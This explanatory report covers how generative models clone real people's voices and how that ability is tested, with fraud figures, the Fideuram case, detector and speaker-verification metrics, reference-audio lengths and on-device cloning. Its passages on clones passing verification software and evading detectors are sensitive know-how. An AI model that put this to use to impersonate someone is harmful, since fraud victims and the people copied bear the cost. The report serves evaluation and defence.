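# Testing and restricting the ability of generative models to impersonate real people

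## Impersonation by generative models and the terms used to test it

A generative model impersonates a real person when it produces speech, video or text that people or machines take to be that person's. To copy a voice, the software takes a recording of someone, called the reference audio, and produces new speech in the same voice from words the user supplies. The person whose voice it copies is called the target. Models can copy a face in much the same way, and a writing style more loosely. Legitimate uses include film dubbing and speech aids for people who have lost their voices. Fraud is the best-known illegitimate use, and the main reason developers have to decide how much of this ability to release, and to whom.

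Any such decision needs a measure of impersonation capability, meaning how reliably a listener or a machine takes a model's output for a specific real person. This differs from realism. A synthetic narrator can sound entirely human but resemble nobody, which doesn't show that the model can impersonate anyone. A copy of a colleague's voice may sound slightly metallic but still be recognisably hers, and a listener in a hurry will attribute the flaw to the phone line. Developers of many speech models advertise high naturalness scores, but these scores don't show whether a model can copy a specific person. To find that out, a tester has to choose a target and compare the copy with that person's real speech.

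### What impersonation fraud costs

The most detailed official figures come from the United States, where the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects the public's reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, lists 22,364 complaints labeled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of its $20.9 billion in losses. According to the trade site PPC Land, this was the first edition to count AI separately. The FBI's tables for older victims mark the category as not captured in 2023 or 2024, so the figures cannot yet show a trend.

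The label is also loose, because it applies to any complaint that refers to AI. Victims who never suspected a fake don't mention AI, which lowers the count. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion lost. But the label would also cover a victim who put money into a bogus "AI trading" scheme and never heard a synthetic voice. Such cases would raise the count, and nobody knows which error is larger.

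The FBI gives no total for losses to cloned voices, and very little of the $893 million can be attributed to them. Its closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Victims claimed losses of just over $5 million from these scams. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-related business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive and ask for a payment. The FBI mentions both machine-written emails and cloned voices under that heading and does not separate them.

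One Italian case involved about twenty times the distress-scam total. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that fraudsters stole €95 million (about $108 million) from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports the pretext that Fideuram's treasury had to make urgent transfers to save a deal abroad. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction. Molesini told his finance department to send the money, most of it to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

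Reuters' two unnamed sources said that the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, so the claim of cloning rests on those sources. Some headlines implied that the fraudsters had also cloned the chief executive's voice, but in Reuters' account he appeared only in writing, and faking a text message doesn't require a generative model. *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, adds that eleven forged documents supported the request, which Reuters does not mention. The cloned voice was therefore only one part of the deception, and no one can say whether the scheme would have failed without it.

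The sums are a little uncertain too. The sources put the recovered money at roughly €53 million and the missing money at about €36 million, which leaves about €6 million unaccounted for. It seems clear that a large transfer was made on false instructions and that the people closest to the case blame a cloned voice for part of the deception. Reuters also describes an earlier Italian case, from 2025, in which fraudsters mimicking a government minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which was later recovered.

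### The three parties a copy may have to fool

In the Fideuram case, the cloned voice had to convince a man who already knew from a message what to expect. A copy may also have to get past software, and two quite different kinds are in use.

Speaker verification software decides whether two recordings come from the same person. A bank might use it to check a caller against a recording the customer made when opening the account. A detector scores whether a recording is bona fide speech, meaning speech recorded from a human, or the output of a model, regardless of whose voice it is.

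These tests measure different things, as a human impressionist shows. A good impressionist may fool the target's friends but fail speaker verification, which relies on measurements of the voice rather than on catchphrases and timing. A detector of synthetic speech should pass the same performance, since a human produced it. Conversely, a synthetic narrator with no target might evade a detector, but it impersonates nobody. A claim that a model fooled people therefore needs a different test from a claim that it fooled a bank's software.

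### Scores, thresholds and errors

Speaker verification starts by turning each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. A neural network produces the list, and its training pushes recordings of one person towards similar lists and recordings of different people towards dissimilar ones. The software then compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, often by cosine similarity:

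similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Real embeddings contain far more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

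To turn a similarity into a decision, someone has to set a threshold above which the software accepts the two voices as one person's. Wherever the threshold is set, the software can reject the right person or accept somebody else. Raising it makes the first error more common and the second less common.

Detectors work with thresholds as well. Suppose that a detector gives each recording a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for speech that seems more likely to be real. Five bona fide recordings score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. Five generated ones score 0.80, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. A generated recording that the detector accepts as real is a missed fake, and a real recording that it flags as generated is a false alarm. Three possible thresholds give these results:

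| Threshold | Missed fakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.85 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error occur at the same rate. Here it is 20%, at a threshold of 0.50. A lower EER is better, and random guessing would give 50%. Researchers also report the EER for speaker verification, where the two errors are rejecting the target speaker and accepting someone else.

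Another common measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. The ten recordings make 25 pairs of one real and one fake. The fake correctly has the lower score in 20 of those pairs, so the AUC is 20/25, or 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Both measures can make a detector look better than it is, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Halving the ten scores above and adding 0.5 keeps them in the same order, so the EER is still 20% and the AUC is still 0.80. But every score now lies above 0.50, and a user who had fixed that threshold in advance would accept all five fakes. The detector with the new scores lacks calibration, which means that its scores are no use at a threshold fixed beforehand. This matters because finding the equal-error threshold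 requires knowing which recordings are fake, and a bank taking a call does not know that.

The EER also does not account for how rare fakes are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings are generated and a detector operates at an EER of 2.6%, which would be a very good result. It would miss one or two of the fakes and flag about 25 of the 950 real recordings. Roughly a third of its alarms would therefore be false, and that share grows as fakes get rarer.

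Much of the research comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges, running since 2015, in which teams build detectors and the organisers score them on shared recordings. The ASVspoof papers name the two errors the other way round, which can mislead readers. In *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers' account of the fifth challenge, a "miss" is a real recording that the detector rejects and a "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts. The evaluation plan for the previous round, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), uses the terms the same way.

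| What happens | Name used here | Name in ASVspoof papers |
|---|---|---|
| The detector accepts a generated recording | Missed fake | False alarm |
| The detector flags a real recording | False alarm | Miss |

The ASVspoof usage makes sense if the detector's task is to find real speech, since a "miss" is then real speech that it rejects. It also matches the vocabulary of speaker verification, where a "miss" is a target speaker whom the software rejects. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a survey of the field, avoids the ambiguity by calling an accepted fake a "false acceptance". The EER is the same under any of these names, but the meaning of a separate "miss rate" or "false alarm rate" depends on the convention used. A reader who confuses the two will mistake a detector that accepts fakes for one that rejects real callers.

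### Passing one test and failing another

Synthetic copies of a person's voice can cause many errors in a speaker verification system yet be mostly easy for a detector to identify. *ASVspoof 5* tested a verification system, built on embeddings and cosine similarity, on its evaluation recordings. The system's EER was about 5% when distinguishing targets from other human speakers, but its error rates were much higher when synthetic copies of the targets replaced those speakers. The best detector in the challenge reached an EER of 2.59% on largely the same recordings.

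Two established detector designs, which the organisers supplied as baselines, had EERs of about 29% and 36% on the same task, so detectors cannot be assumed to have solved the problem. A claim that a model fools detectors is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which detector.

Improving speaker verification does not close the gap either. *t-DCF* (2018), a paper on assessing verification and detection together, considers a worst case in which a fake scores exactly as the target's own speech would. A verification system that rejects the true customer only 1% of the time would then accept the fake 99% of the time, because it checks only whether the voice matches, and it does. Only a different kind of test, such as a detector, can catch a copy that good, so the two are run together and a caller has to pass both.

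Neither piece of software can substitute for the listener. A person on the phone has information the software lacks, such as what the caller knows and whether the request makes sense. People can also be rushed, or prepared by an earlier message, as Molesini was. A detector with a low EER could have helped him only if it had been running on the call.

### Why voice comes first, and where faces and writing enter

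Voice is the main case largely because researchers have measured it most. ASVspoof alone has run five rounds with shared recordings and published error rates, and speaker verification provides an existing way to measure resemblance. Voice also suits fraud because a phone call shows no face and people expect imperfect sound. Recordings to copy are also easy to find. One situation *ASVspoof 5* aims to model is an attacker using speech that the target has posted on social media.

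Faked faces mostly appear together with faked voices. The FBI describes investment clubs that lure victims with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives, and online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not quite match the sound. The basic concepts of voice testing also apply to faces, since face recognition also reduces a picture to an embedding and compares its similarity to another embedding against a threshold. But a viewer on a video call can check both the face and whether it matches the voice, so a test of the voice alone cannot show how convincing the call would be.

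Writing differs from other forms of impersonation because a short message contains very little of anyone's style. Chat generators can quickly produce emails that mimic a company's chief executive, as the FBI notes, but recipients are persuaded mostly by the name and the account a message seems to come from. The WhatsApp message to Molesini worked, and there is no sign that it had to sound much like Messina. A copied style should matter more in a long correspondence with someone who knows the target well, and a test of written impersonation would need samples long enough for the style to show.

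## How a voice is cloned and how much recorded speech it takes

Copying a voice takes far less material than copying a writing style. Several current models accept three seconds of speech, about one short sentence. The quality of the copy depends on how long and how clean the recording is, and on what the model does with it.

A model can reduce a recording of a person's voice to a speaker embedding, a set of numbers that describes the voice, and use it to generate new speech in that voice. It can instead treat the recording as the start of a longer one and continue it. Both are forms of zero-shot cloning, which copies a voice without further training. Developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on recordings of one target.

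### Cloning from a speaker embedding

The embeddings that speaker verification uses to compare voices can also help to clone a voice. A speaker encoder network computes an embedding from the reference audio, and a speech generator receives it along with the text to be spoken. The generator is trained to reproduce recorded clips, given the words of each clip and an embedding of its speaker. After training on enough speakers, it has learned how changes in the embedding should change the sound, and it can then use the embedding of someone who was not in its training data.

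*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) describes an early system of this kind, whose encoder came from speaker verification software. Newer systems often train the encoder together with the generator. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in Qwen3-TTS, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

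An embedding has the same length however long the recording is. In ZONOS3-Mini, which the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026, it has 192 numbers, according to the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026). A list that short can hold the general character of a voice, such as its pitch and timbre (the quality that separates two people singing the same note), but much less about how the person speaks from one moment to the next. Training also leads encoders from verification software to drop such detail, because it pushes all recordings of one person towards the same list, whether the person was bored or furious.

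Cloning often fails to preserve a speaker's accent. *U-Style* (2023) compared several cloning systems and found that one relying on a single embedding often lost it. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) explain in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* that models trained to keep their average error low also tend to produce voices closer to the population norm. The copy sounds human but loses some of what made the original voice individual.

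### Continuing a recording

Continuation keeps more of the recording. It starts with a codec, software that compresses audio, which turns the reference into a sequence of codes from fixed lists. These codes, or audio tokens, play the part that fragments of words play in a chatbot. ZONOS3-Mini's codec describes each second of sound in 15 frames of ten codes. Each code is one of 4,096 options and so takes 12 bits to store:

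15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits per second

Three seconds of reference audio become 450 codes and a minute becomes 9,000, whereas the embedding would be 192 numbers in either case.

A speech model can continue a recording the way a chatbot continues a text, by predicting the next token. It typically receives the reference codes, a transcript of the reference and the new text, and produces further codes until it has spoken the new text. The codec then turns these codes into sound. Recordings rarely change speaker partway through, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. It may well have the same echo and microphone hiss too, because the codes describe everything audible. Clark and colleagues note that raw audio references carry recording conditions and manner of speaking as well as identity.

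The weak point is the join between the reference transcript and the new text. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested this on Qwen3-TTS by replacing one word in the middle of the transcript and leaving the audio unchanged. The share of outputs they flagged for repeated, skipped or invented words rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. It reached 65% with three-word transcripts and fell below 20% once the transcript was longer than eight words. The false word appeared in 7% of the outputs, nearly always near the beginning. They flagged outputs by duration alone, which overstates the rates, but the comparison should hold.

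Long reference recordings can also cause errors. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of the commercial Turkish speech model of that name complained of skipped words, silent gaps and loops when the service generated speech as a continuation of the reference recording. With references of 20 seconds or more, it skipped about half of every text. The company switched to using the reference audio only as an example of the voice, with no transcript, and added automatic checks on the output. The share of skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7% over 200 test passages, and on clean references the resemblance to the speaker did not change.

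It would be natural to expect continuation to give the closer copy, since it has more to work with. The evidence is mixed:

- *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that adding a recorded prompt to an embedding raised similarity, but that listeners found the embedding-only version more natural.
- Hu and colleagues state that continuation better preserves prosody, meaning the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. Baroudi and colleagues found the opposite on all four of their collections of recordings. Continuation did copy timbre better from clean audio, with a speaker score of 80 out of 100 against 62 on read speech.
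- In ZONOS3-Mini the embedding wins easily, with an average similarity of 81.2 on a 100-point scale against 69.8 for raw audio.

Most of the ZONOS3-Mini gap comes from noisy recordings, where the scores were 77.3 and 58.1. Training may also explain some of it. Clark and colleagues say they briefly trained the embedding route with the target clip itself as the reference, which improves similarity scores. They also expect raw audio to do well in larger models. The better method therefore seems to depend on the model and the recording.

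Developers can also combine the two methods. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, using a model that generates video and its soundtrack together. They put the compressed reference in front of the new audio and used an embedding to adjust everything after the reference, which required one new layer and a short period of training. Their larger model scored higher on similarity than five established systems. It also copied the acoustic quirks of the recording, while some of the other systems produced a cleaner, studio-like voice that was less like the speaker's. However, it got 5.8% of words wrong, compared with about 1% for most of the speech-only systems.

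### Fine-tuning on one target

In fine-tuning, developers train the model on recordings of the target with transcripts, adjusting its internal weights until it reproduces the recordings well. The model then uses the target's speaking habits by default and no longer has to infer them from a few seconds of sound. This requires a separate round of training for each person.

Cloning a voice used to require a lot of recorded speech. In *Adapter-Based Extension of Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech Model for New Speakers*, Hsieh, Ghosh and Ginsburg (2023) put the usual amount at several hours of high-quality recordings per speaker, and warned that adding a new voice could damage those the model had already learned. They proposed freezing the model and training only a few small added modules, called adapters.

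Alania-2 also uses small adapters, each trained on one to five minutes of speech. Across four speakers, Saygili and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.77 for the fine-tuned copies and 0.65 for zero-shot copies of the same people.

More speech did not always help. For one speaker, an adapter trained on 580 seconds scored 0.68, while another trained on 78 seconds scored 0.72. Saygili and colleagues suspect that, with only minutes of speech to learn from, using recordings from the right session matters more than having more of them. If so, fine-tuning partly learns how the person sounded in a particular session.

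### From hours to seconds

The oldest systems produced a voice by joining fragments from a library of recordings. Sun and colleagues explain that each new voice required a new library. Fine-tuning still took hours per speaker. In 2023, Microsoft presented VALL-E, which took a three-second recording as input, and in 2024 OpenAI said that its Voice Engine worked from a single 15-second sample.

| System | Year | Reference audio |
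|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | 2023 | 3 seconds |
| Voice Engine | 2024 | 15 seconds |
| MiniMax-Speech | 2025 | No exact minimum stated |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2026 | 3 seconds |
| Alania-2 (zero-shot) | 2026 | Accepts 3–30 seconds, recommends 20–30 |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 2026 | 1–60 seconds during training |

The figures are not fully comparable. Some are the length used in a demonstration, one is a range that a service accepts, and ZONOS3-Mini's is the length of the voice samples used in its training. They also make the change look more sudden than it was. In 2018, the system in *Transfer Learning* already came close to its best performance with two seconds of audio, though its best was only about 3.3 on a five-point scale of similarity. The minimum length has barely changed since then, and models have mainly improved at cloning a voice from a few seconds of speech.

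Much of that improvement probably comes from training on other people's speech. A model that has learned how voices vary across a huge number of speakers needs less speech from a new speaker to clone their voice. In its comparison, *U-Style* attributes VALL-E's lead to the size of the training data. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-TTS on more than five million hours. Zyphra expanded its training collection from 200,000 hours for the first Zonos model to over six million for the second, according to *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026).

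Alania-2 was trained on only 18,195 hours of speech, but a larger model generated 90% of it, so Alania-2 acquired much of what that model had learned.

### How similarity changes with length

A claim in circulation is that similarity rises between three and about 15 seconds of reference audio and then levels off. The Qwen3-TTS report does not support it. The report advertises three-second cloning, but none of its experiments varies the length of the reference. Other researchers have done so:

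| Study | Measure | Similarity by length of reference |
|---|---|---|
| *Transfer Learning* | Listener rating, 1 to 5 | 2.85 at 1 s; 3.17 at 2 s; 3.31 at 3 s; 3.28 at 5 s; 3.18 at 10 s |
| *MambaVoiceCloning* | Listener rating, 1 to 5 | 3.87 at 2 s; 3.94 at 4 s; 4.02 at 6 s; 4.03 at 8 s |
| Saygili and colleagues | Cosine similarity | 0.56 at 5 s; 0.64–0.67 at 20–30 s |

In the 2018 system, using more than about three seconds of audio did little to improve the copies. Speaker verification tests showed a similar pattern, with an equal error rate (EER) of 17.3% for copies made from one second of audio, 10.5% from five and 11.5% from ten. A lower EER means that the software matched the copies to the right people more reliably. *Transfer Learning* attributes the plateau to the small capacity of the embedding, since extra audio can't improve this list of numbers once it is as accurate as it can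 be.

*MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), which also summarises the reference in an embedding, reports that ratings level off at six to eight seconds of reference speech. Ratings rose only 0.16 points between two seconds and eight, and each has a margin of about 0.1, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. *The ISCSLP 2024 Conversational Voice Clone (CoVoC) Challenge* (2024), which compared systems from several teams, found the clearest improvement between references under five seconds and those of five to ten seconds.

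Alania-2 kept improving for longer and did best with 20 to 30 seconds of reference audio. The test covered four speakers, three texts and three attempts at each. Saygili and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, but the improvement over five seconds was roughly twice that. Beyond 30 seconds, the model's speech became much less accurate, with a character error rate of 47% for one minute of reference audio and 90% for two minutes.

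The gains from longer recordings do level off, but there is no good evidence that they do so at 15 seconds in every model. They levelled off at about three to five seconds in one model, six to eight in another and at least 20 in a third. Where this happens seems to depend on how much the model can store about a speaker and on the reference recordings used to train it. Mikheev and colleagues, for instance, trained their model on references of 1.2 to 4 seconds, so it probably would not make good use of a minute of speech.

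A cloned voice can stop improving with more recorded speech and still not be convincing. The best evidence comes from a small listening test by Baroudi and colleagues. Three listeners heard a real recording from a collection of meetings and a copy saying the same words, and had to pick the real one. The reference recordings in that collection averaged 84 words, or roughly half a minute of speech. The listeners picked the Qwen3-TTS copy in 36% of rounds when it was made from an embedding and in 27% when it was made by continuation. A perfect copy would have been picked in 50%.

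This was a hard test for the copies because listeners could compare them with the real voice, whereas a person answering the phone has to rely on memory. Listeners noticed missing background sounds, missing breaths, an unnaturally steady pace and flat emotion, but none of the clues they mentioned concerned the timbre of the voice.

### What more speech adds

In *Target Speaker Adaptation in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Lakshminarayana, Zalkow and colleagues at AudioLabs, an audio research institute in Erlangen, Germany, compared cloning a voice from a few seconds of speech with cloning it from hours of speech. They gave four zero-shot models a single sample of each target and fine-tuned a fifth model, AdapterMix, on 20 minutes of speech. For a sixth, the much smaller ForwardTacotron, they used all their recordings, seven hours from a man and 23 hours from a woman, training one version from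 scratch and fine-tuning another.

Fine-tuning ForwardTacotron reproduced the speaker's voice about as closely as the zero-shot models did and needed much less computing, but listeners rated it lower on average. Lakshminarayana and colleagues then reduced the training speech to two hours and to 20 minutes, added noisy copies of the recordings, and report that quality remained largely intact.

In this comparison, the model given seven hours of the target's speech produced no closer a likeness than the models given one sample, but it was also smaller. ForwardTacotron has 56 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from 60 hours of speech, while two of the zero-shot models learned from 100,000 hours. The result shows that plenty of target speech can make up for a modest model, but a strong model might still benefit from the same amount of speech.

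Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, ran a better-controlled test that used Qwen3-TTS as the base model throughout. They cloned the voices of 37 speakers, 17 Chinese and 20 English, and compared each copy with a real recording of the same sentence. One version received ten seconds of speech. Another was fine-tuned separately on each speaker's full set of recordings, about 1.7 hours on average. They also built LPTTS, which adds a component that condenses a long recording into 32 summaries of how the person speaks.

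| Version | Speech from the target | Voice similarity (Chinese / English) | Listener rating of prosody, 1 to 5 | Errors in the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10 seconds | 0.56 / 0.77 | 2.94 / 3.13 | 0.73% / 1.32% |
| Fine-tuned | About 1.7 hours | 0.57 / 0.78 | 3.47 / 3.27 | 1.78% / 1.93% |
| LPTTS before final training | 10 minutes | 0.58 / 0.79 | 3.24 / 3.20 | 1.29% / 1.95% |
| LPTTS | 10 minutes | 0.57 / 0.78 | 3.53 / 3.53 | 1.03% / 1.64% |

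Similarity barely changed in any version. The manner of speaking improved, but fine-tuning also caused more errors in the words. Without any training on the target speaker, LPTTS did at least as well as fine-tuning. However, some of its advantage came from a final round of training against a model of one expressive speaker, since the version without that round scored lower with the same ten minutes of speech.

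Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of length by giving the finished LPTTS between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of speech. Pace, emphasis and intonation generally improved with up to about ten minutes of speech, but not beyond that. Similarity stayed flat throughout, as one would expect, because LPTTS takes timbre from a separate encoder and was designed to use the long recording for prosody.

The large gain in similarity from fine-tuning Alania-2 doesn't fit this pattern. This may be because Alania-2 is a smaller model whose zero-shot copies left more room for improvement, or because of the effect of the recording session. The two studies also used different encoders to measure similarity, so their scores are not on the same scale.

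How well a cloned voice conveys emotion depends on the kind of recording as well as its length. Ten minutes of someone reading aloud may contain little information about how that person sounds in a panic. Baroudi and colleagues found that pitch and timing were especially hard to copy from short clips of acted emotional speech. In the *CoVoC Challenge*, copies made from conversational recordings sounded more spontaneous than those made from read speech.

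Small errors also build up over long passages. When Saygili and colleagues based each stretch of a long text on the end of the previous one, errors in the words decreased, but similarity fell by 0.06 to 0.07 and the voice drifted. Alania-2 therefore goes back to the original reference for every stretch. Hu and colleagues report word error rates below 2% on texts of up to 2,000 words. But they had fine-tuned the model on the voice they used, and word error rates don't measure how closely the voice matches, so the result doesn't show that a voice copied from three seconds of speech would stay recognisable for ten minutes.

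### Noise, language and accent

Poor recording quality can harm a voice clone more than a short recording does. In the tests by Baroudi and colleagues, the type of recording explained 63% of the variation in overall scores, while the choice of system explained only 15%. When Qwen3-TTS cloned voices by continuing the recording, its speaker score fell from 80 on read speech to 52 on meetings and 32 on air-traffic radio.

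Background noise 12 decibels below the speech made Alania-2 skip between 29% and 49% of the words. Saygili and colleagues also compared the cleanest 20 seconds of a longer recording with the first 20 seconds. The cleanest section gave a similarity of 0.67 and the first gave 0.64, a small difference by their own standard, but the cleanest section produced fewer errors. The effect of a noisy reference depends on the method. With noisy recordings instead of clean ones, similarity fell by six points for ZONOS3-Mini's embedding route and by 18 points for its raw-audio route.

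When the recording is in one language and the cloned voice has to speak another, the model must infer how the speaker would pronounce sounds that the recording may not contain. Alania-2 does this poorly. Its Turkish copies of people recorded in English reached a similarity of only 0.41, while a model more than four times its size, trained further on the same data, reached 0.64. This suggests that the main limit is the breadth of what the model has learned rather than the length of the recording, although the Alania-2 figure was measured before its last stage of training.

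Hu and colleagues report that Qwen3-TTS performs well when a cloned voice speaks another language. For Korean speech in a Chinese speaker's voice, its error rate was 4.8%, against 14.4% for a competitor. The error rate is based on wrong words and doesn't measure whether the voice still resembles the speaker's.

Accents are difficult to reproduce even within one language. According to Sun and colleagues, a model may pronounce common words consistently but rare ones with an irregular accent. Clark and colleagues tried to control the accent directly, using a separate adapter for each of 14 accents in English. With the adapters at full strength, software recognised the intended accent in 39% of outputs, up from 13%, but the share of wrong words rose from under 4% to about 14%. A target with an unusual accent is therefore probably harder to copy well, and people who know the target may be the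 first to notice the flaws.

### The hardware it takes

Voice cloning no longer requires a server. ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million parameters but uses only about 100 million at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each step. This reduces computation but not storage, because the device still has to hold every expert. The compressed versions take up between 0.66 and 1.03 gigabytes.

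The codec also reduces computation. It uses 15 frames for each second of sound, so its sequences are 5.7 times shorter than those in ZONOS2, the model's predecessor from June 2026.

ZONOS3-Mini can run in a web browser on a Pixel 9 phone, where it generates speech as fast as it is played back and produces the first sound in under 800 milliseconds. On a MacBook Air with an M3 chip, the wait is under 450 milliseconds. *Клонирование голоса перебралось в телефон. Новая модель запускается прямо в браузере* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, gives shorter waits of 570 milliseconds for the phone and 150 for the laptop. All these figures come from Zyphra's own tests, and even the longer waits are short enough for a conversation. Antipov adds that neither the voice sample nor the generated speech has to leave the device.

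Despite its small size, ZONOS3-Mini averaged 81.2 for similarity in Zyphra's tests when using its embedding route, against 68.8 for ZONOS2, which has eight billion parameters, about nine times as many. On clean recordings in four languages, ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1, close to the commercial services ElevenLabs v4 (82.9) and Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (85.0). With noisy reference recordings, it got 5% of words wrong, against about 3% for those two services. Genuine second recordings of the same speakers averaged only 73.8 in the wider test, so a score above 80 does not mean that a clone sounds more like the speaker than a real recording does.

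In April 2026, the company Gradium (2026) described Phonon, another model about as small as ZONOS3-Mini. Phonon has about 100 million parameters, clones a voice from a ten-second sample and can run in a browser. Gradium reports that it runs at six times real-time speed on a single MacBook processor core.

Building such a model is still expensive. ZONOS3-Mini took 112 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips about two and a half days to train, according to Antipov, and it learned from 6.1 million hours of speech. But only the developer bears that cost, and anyone who downloads the finished model can run it on an ordinary phone or laptop.

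## Measuring how closely a copy matches a person

Most of the similarity figures that developers publish for voice-cloning models come from software, which is cheap to run and gives the same result every time. Listening tests cost more and are less consistent, but they measure how a clone sounds to people, who are usually the ones answering the phone when a cloned voice calls. Software and listeners often disagree about how closely a clone matches the real voice.

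### From a similarity score to an acceptance rate

To measure similarity with software, the tester compares the clone with a real recording of the target, preferably one that the cloning model did not use as its reference. Otherwise the clone may match partly because the model has reproduced the sound of the same microphone and room. An encoder converts both recordings into speaker embeddings, and the tester calculates their cosine similarity, as speaker verification software does.

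To interpret the result, the tester also runs the same encoder on many pairs of real recordings, with some pairs from one person and others from two, and uses the scores to set a threshold. This might be the equal-error point, or the point where only 1% of the different-person pairs pass. The acceptance rate is the share of clones that score above the threshold.

The acceptance rate and the average similarity can point in opposite directions. Suppose that two models each clone the same five people and the threshold is 0.70:

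| | Similarity for each target | Average | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.66, 0.67, 0.68, 0.68, 0.66 | 0.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Model B | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.65 | 3 of 5 |

Model A has the higher average but never gets past the software. Model B gets past it for three of the five people, a risk to them that its lower average does not reflect.

### What an average similarity score hides

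Similarity scores from different encoders are not on the same scale. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran eleven speech models on the same 9,800 pairs of recordings, most of which included an artificial blend of two voices. Its figures imply an average similarity of about 0.95 with the x-vector encoder, 0.74 with resemblyzer and roughly 0.4 with ECAPA-TDNN. A score of 0.8 would therefore be below average with x-vector but very high with ECAPA-TDNN.

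A similarity score can also be inflated if the model learned from the encoder used to compute it. Some speech generators receive the encoder's embeddings as input, and a developer can also train a generator directly to raise its similarity score. The generator may then learn to reproduce whatever that encoder responds to, including details that no listener would notice. When copies score higher than genuine recordings, as ZONOS3-Mini's did, the score reflects something besides identity, whatever the cause. Testers can reduce the problem by using an encoder that played no part in training the model.

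Averages also hide large differences between targets. Tang and Groh asked listeners to compare 400 clones with real recordings of the people they copied. A majority accepted the clone as the same person in 58% of pairs and rejected it in 26%, and the vote tied in the rest. Listeners almost unanimously accepted the clones of some voices and rejected those of others. Some of this spread is chance, because only about ten people judged each clone. Still, a developer who tests only a handful of voices could easily get an unrepresentative result.

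### When software matches a clone to the wrong person

A voice clone can pass the similarity threshold for its target and be just as close to someone else's voice. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, measured how often this happens with Japanese voice actors, who might want to use software that compares voices to find unauthorised copies of their own.

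Kato collected about 63 hours of recordings from 1,168 actors and compiled a list of roughly 1,100 of them, with an average embedding for each. Two programs then cloned the voices of 120 listed actors. One program, Seed-VC, converts one person's speech into another person's voice. Kato compared each clone with every actor on the list, using a threshold set on real recordings. The programs also cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not on the list, so any match was false.

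The results for Seed-VC depended heavily on the encoder:

| Result for Seed-VC clones | General encoder, trained on English speech | Encoder trained on Japanese voice actors |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the threshold for the target | 68% | 82% |
| Closest match was another actor, above the threshold | 19% | 1.5% |
| Target not on the list, but an actor on it matched | 54% | 14% |

With the general encoder, each clone of a listed actor passed the threshold for an average of 3.7 other people on the list. When Kato raised the threshold so that only about 1% of real recordings from different people would match, wrong attributions fell to 0.3%, but only 14% of the clones still matched their targets. At that setting, the encoder trained on voice actors matched 57% of the clones to their targets, with almost no wrong attributions.

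Cloning causes only some of the false matches. Real recordings of the freelance actors produced false matches almost as often as their clones did, at 49% with the general encoder. Trained voices have similar embeddings, and each actor performs in many styles, so one person's range overlaps with another's. Kato also tested 60 invented voices, generated from written descriptions with no target speaker. The general encoder matched 17% of them to a real actor, and the specialised one matched 12%.

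The clones were missed for a different reason. The threshold had been set on real recordings, and the clones' embeddings, as a group, differed slightly from those of real speech. Clones of the same actor nearly always resembled each other, which shows that the embeddings had still captured whom they copied.

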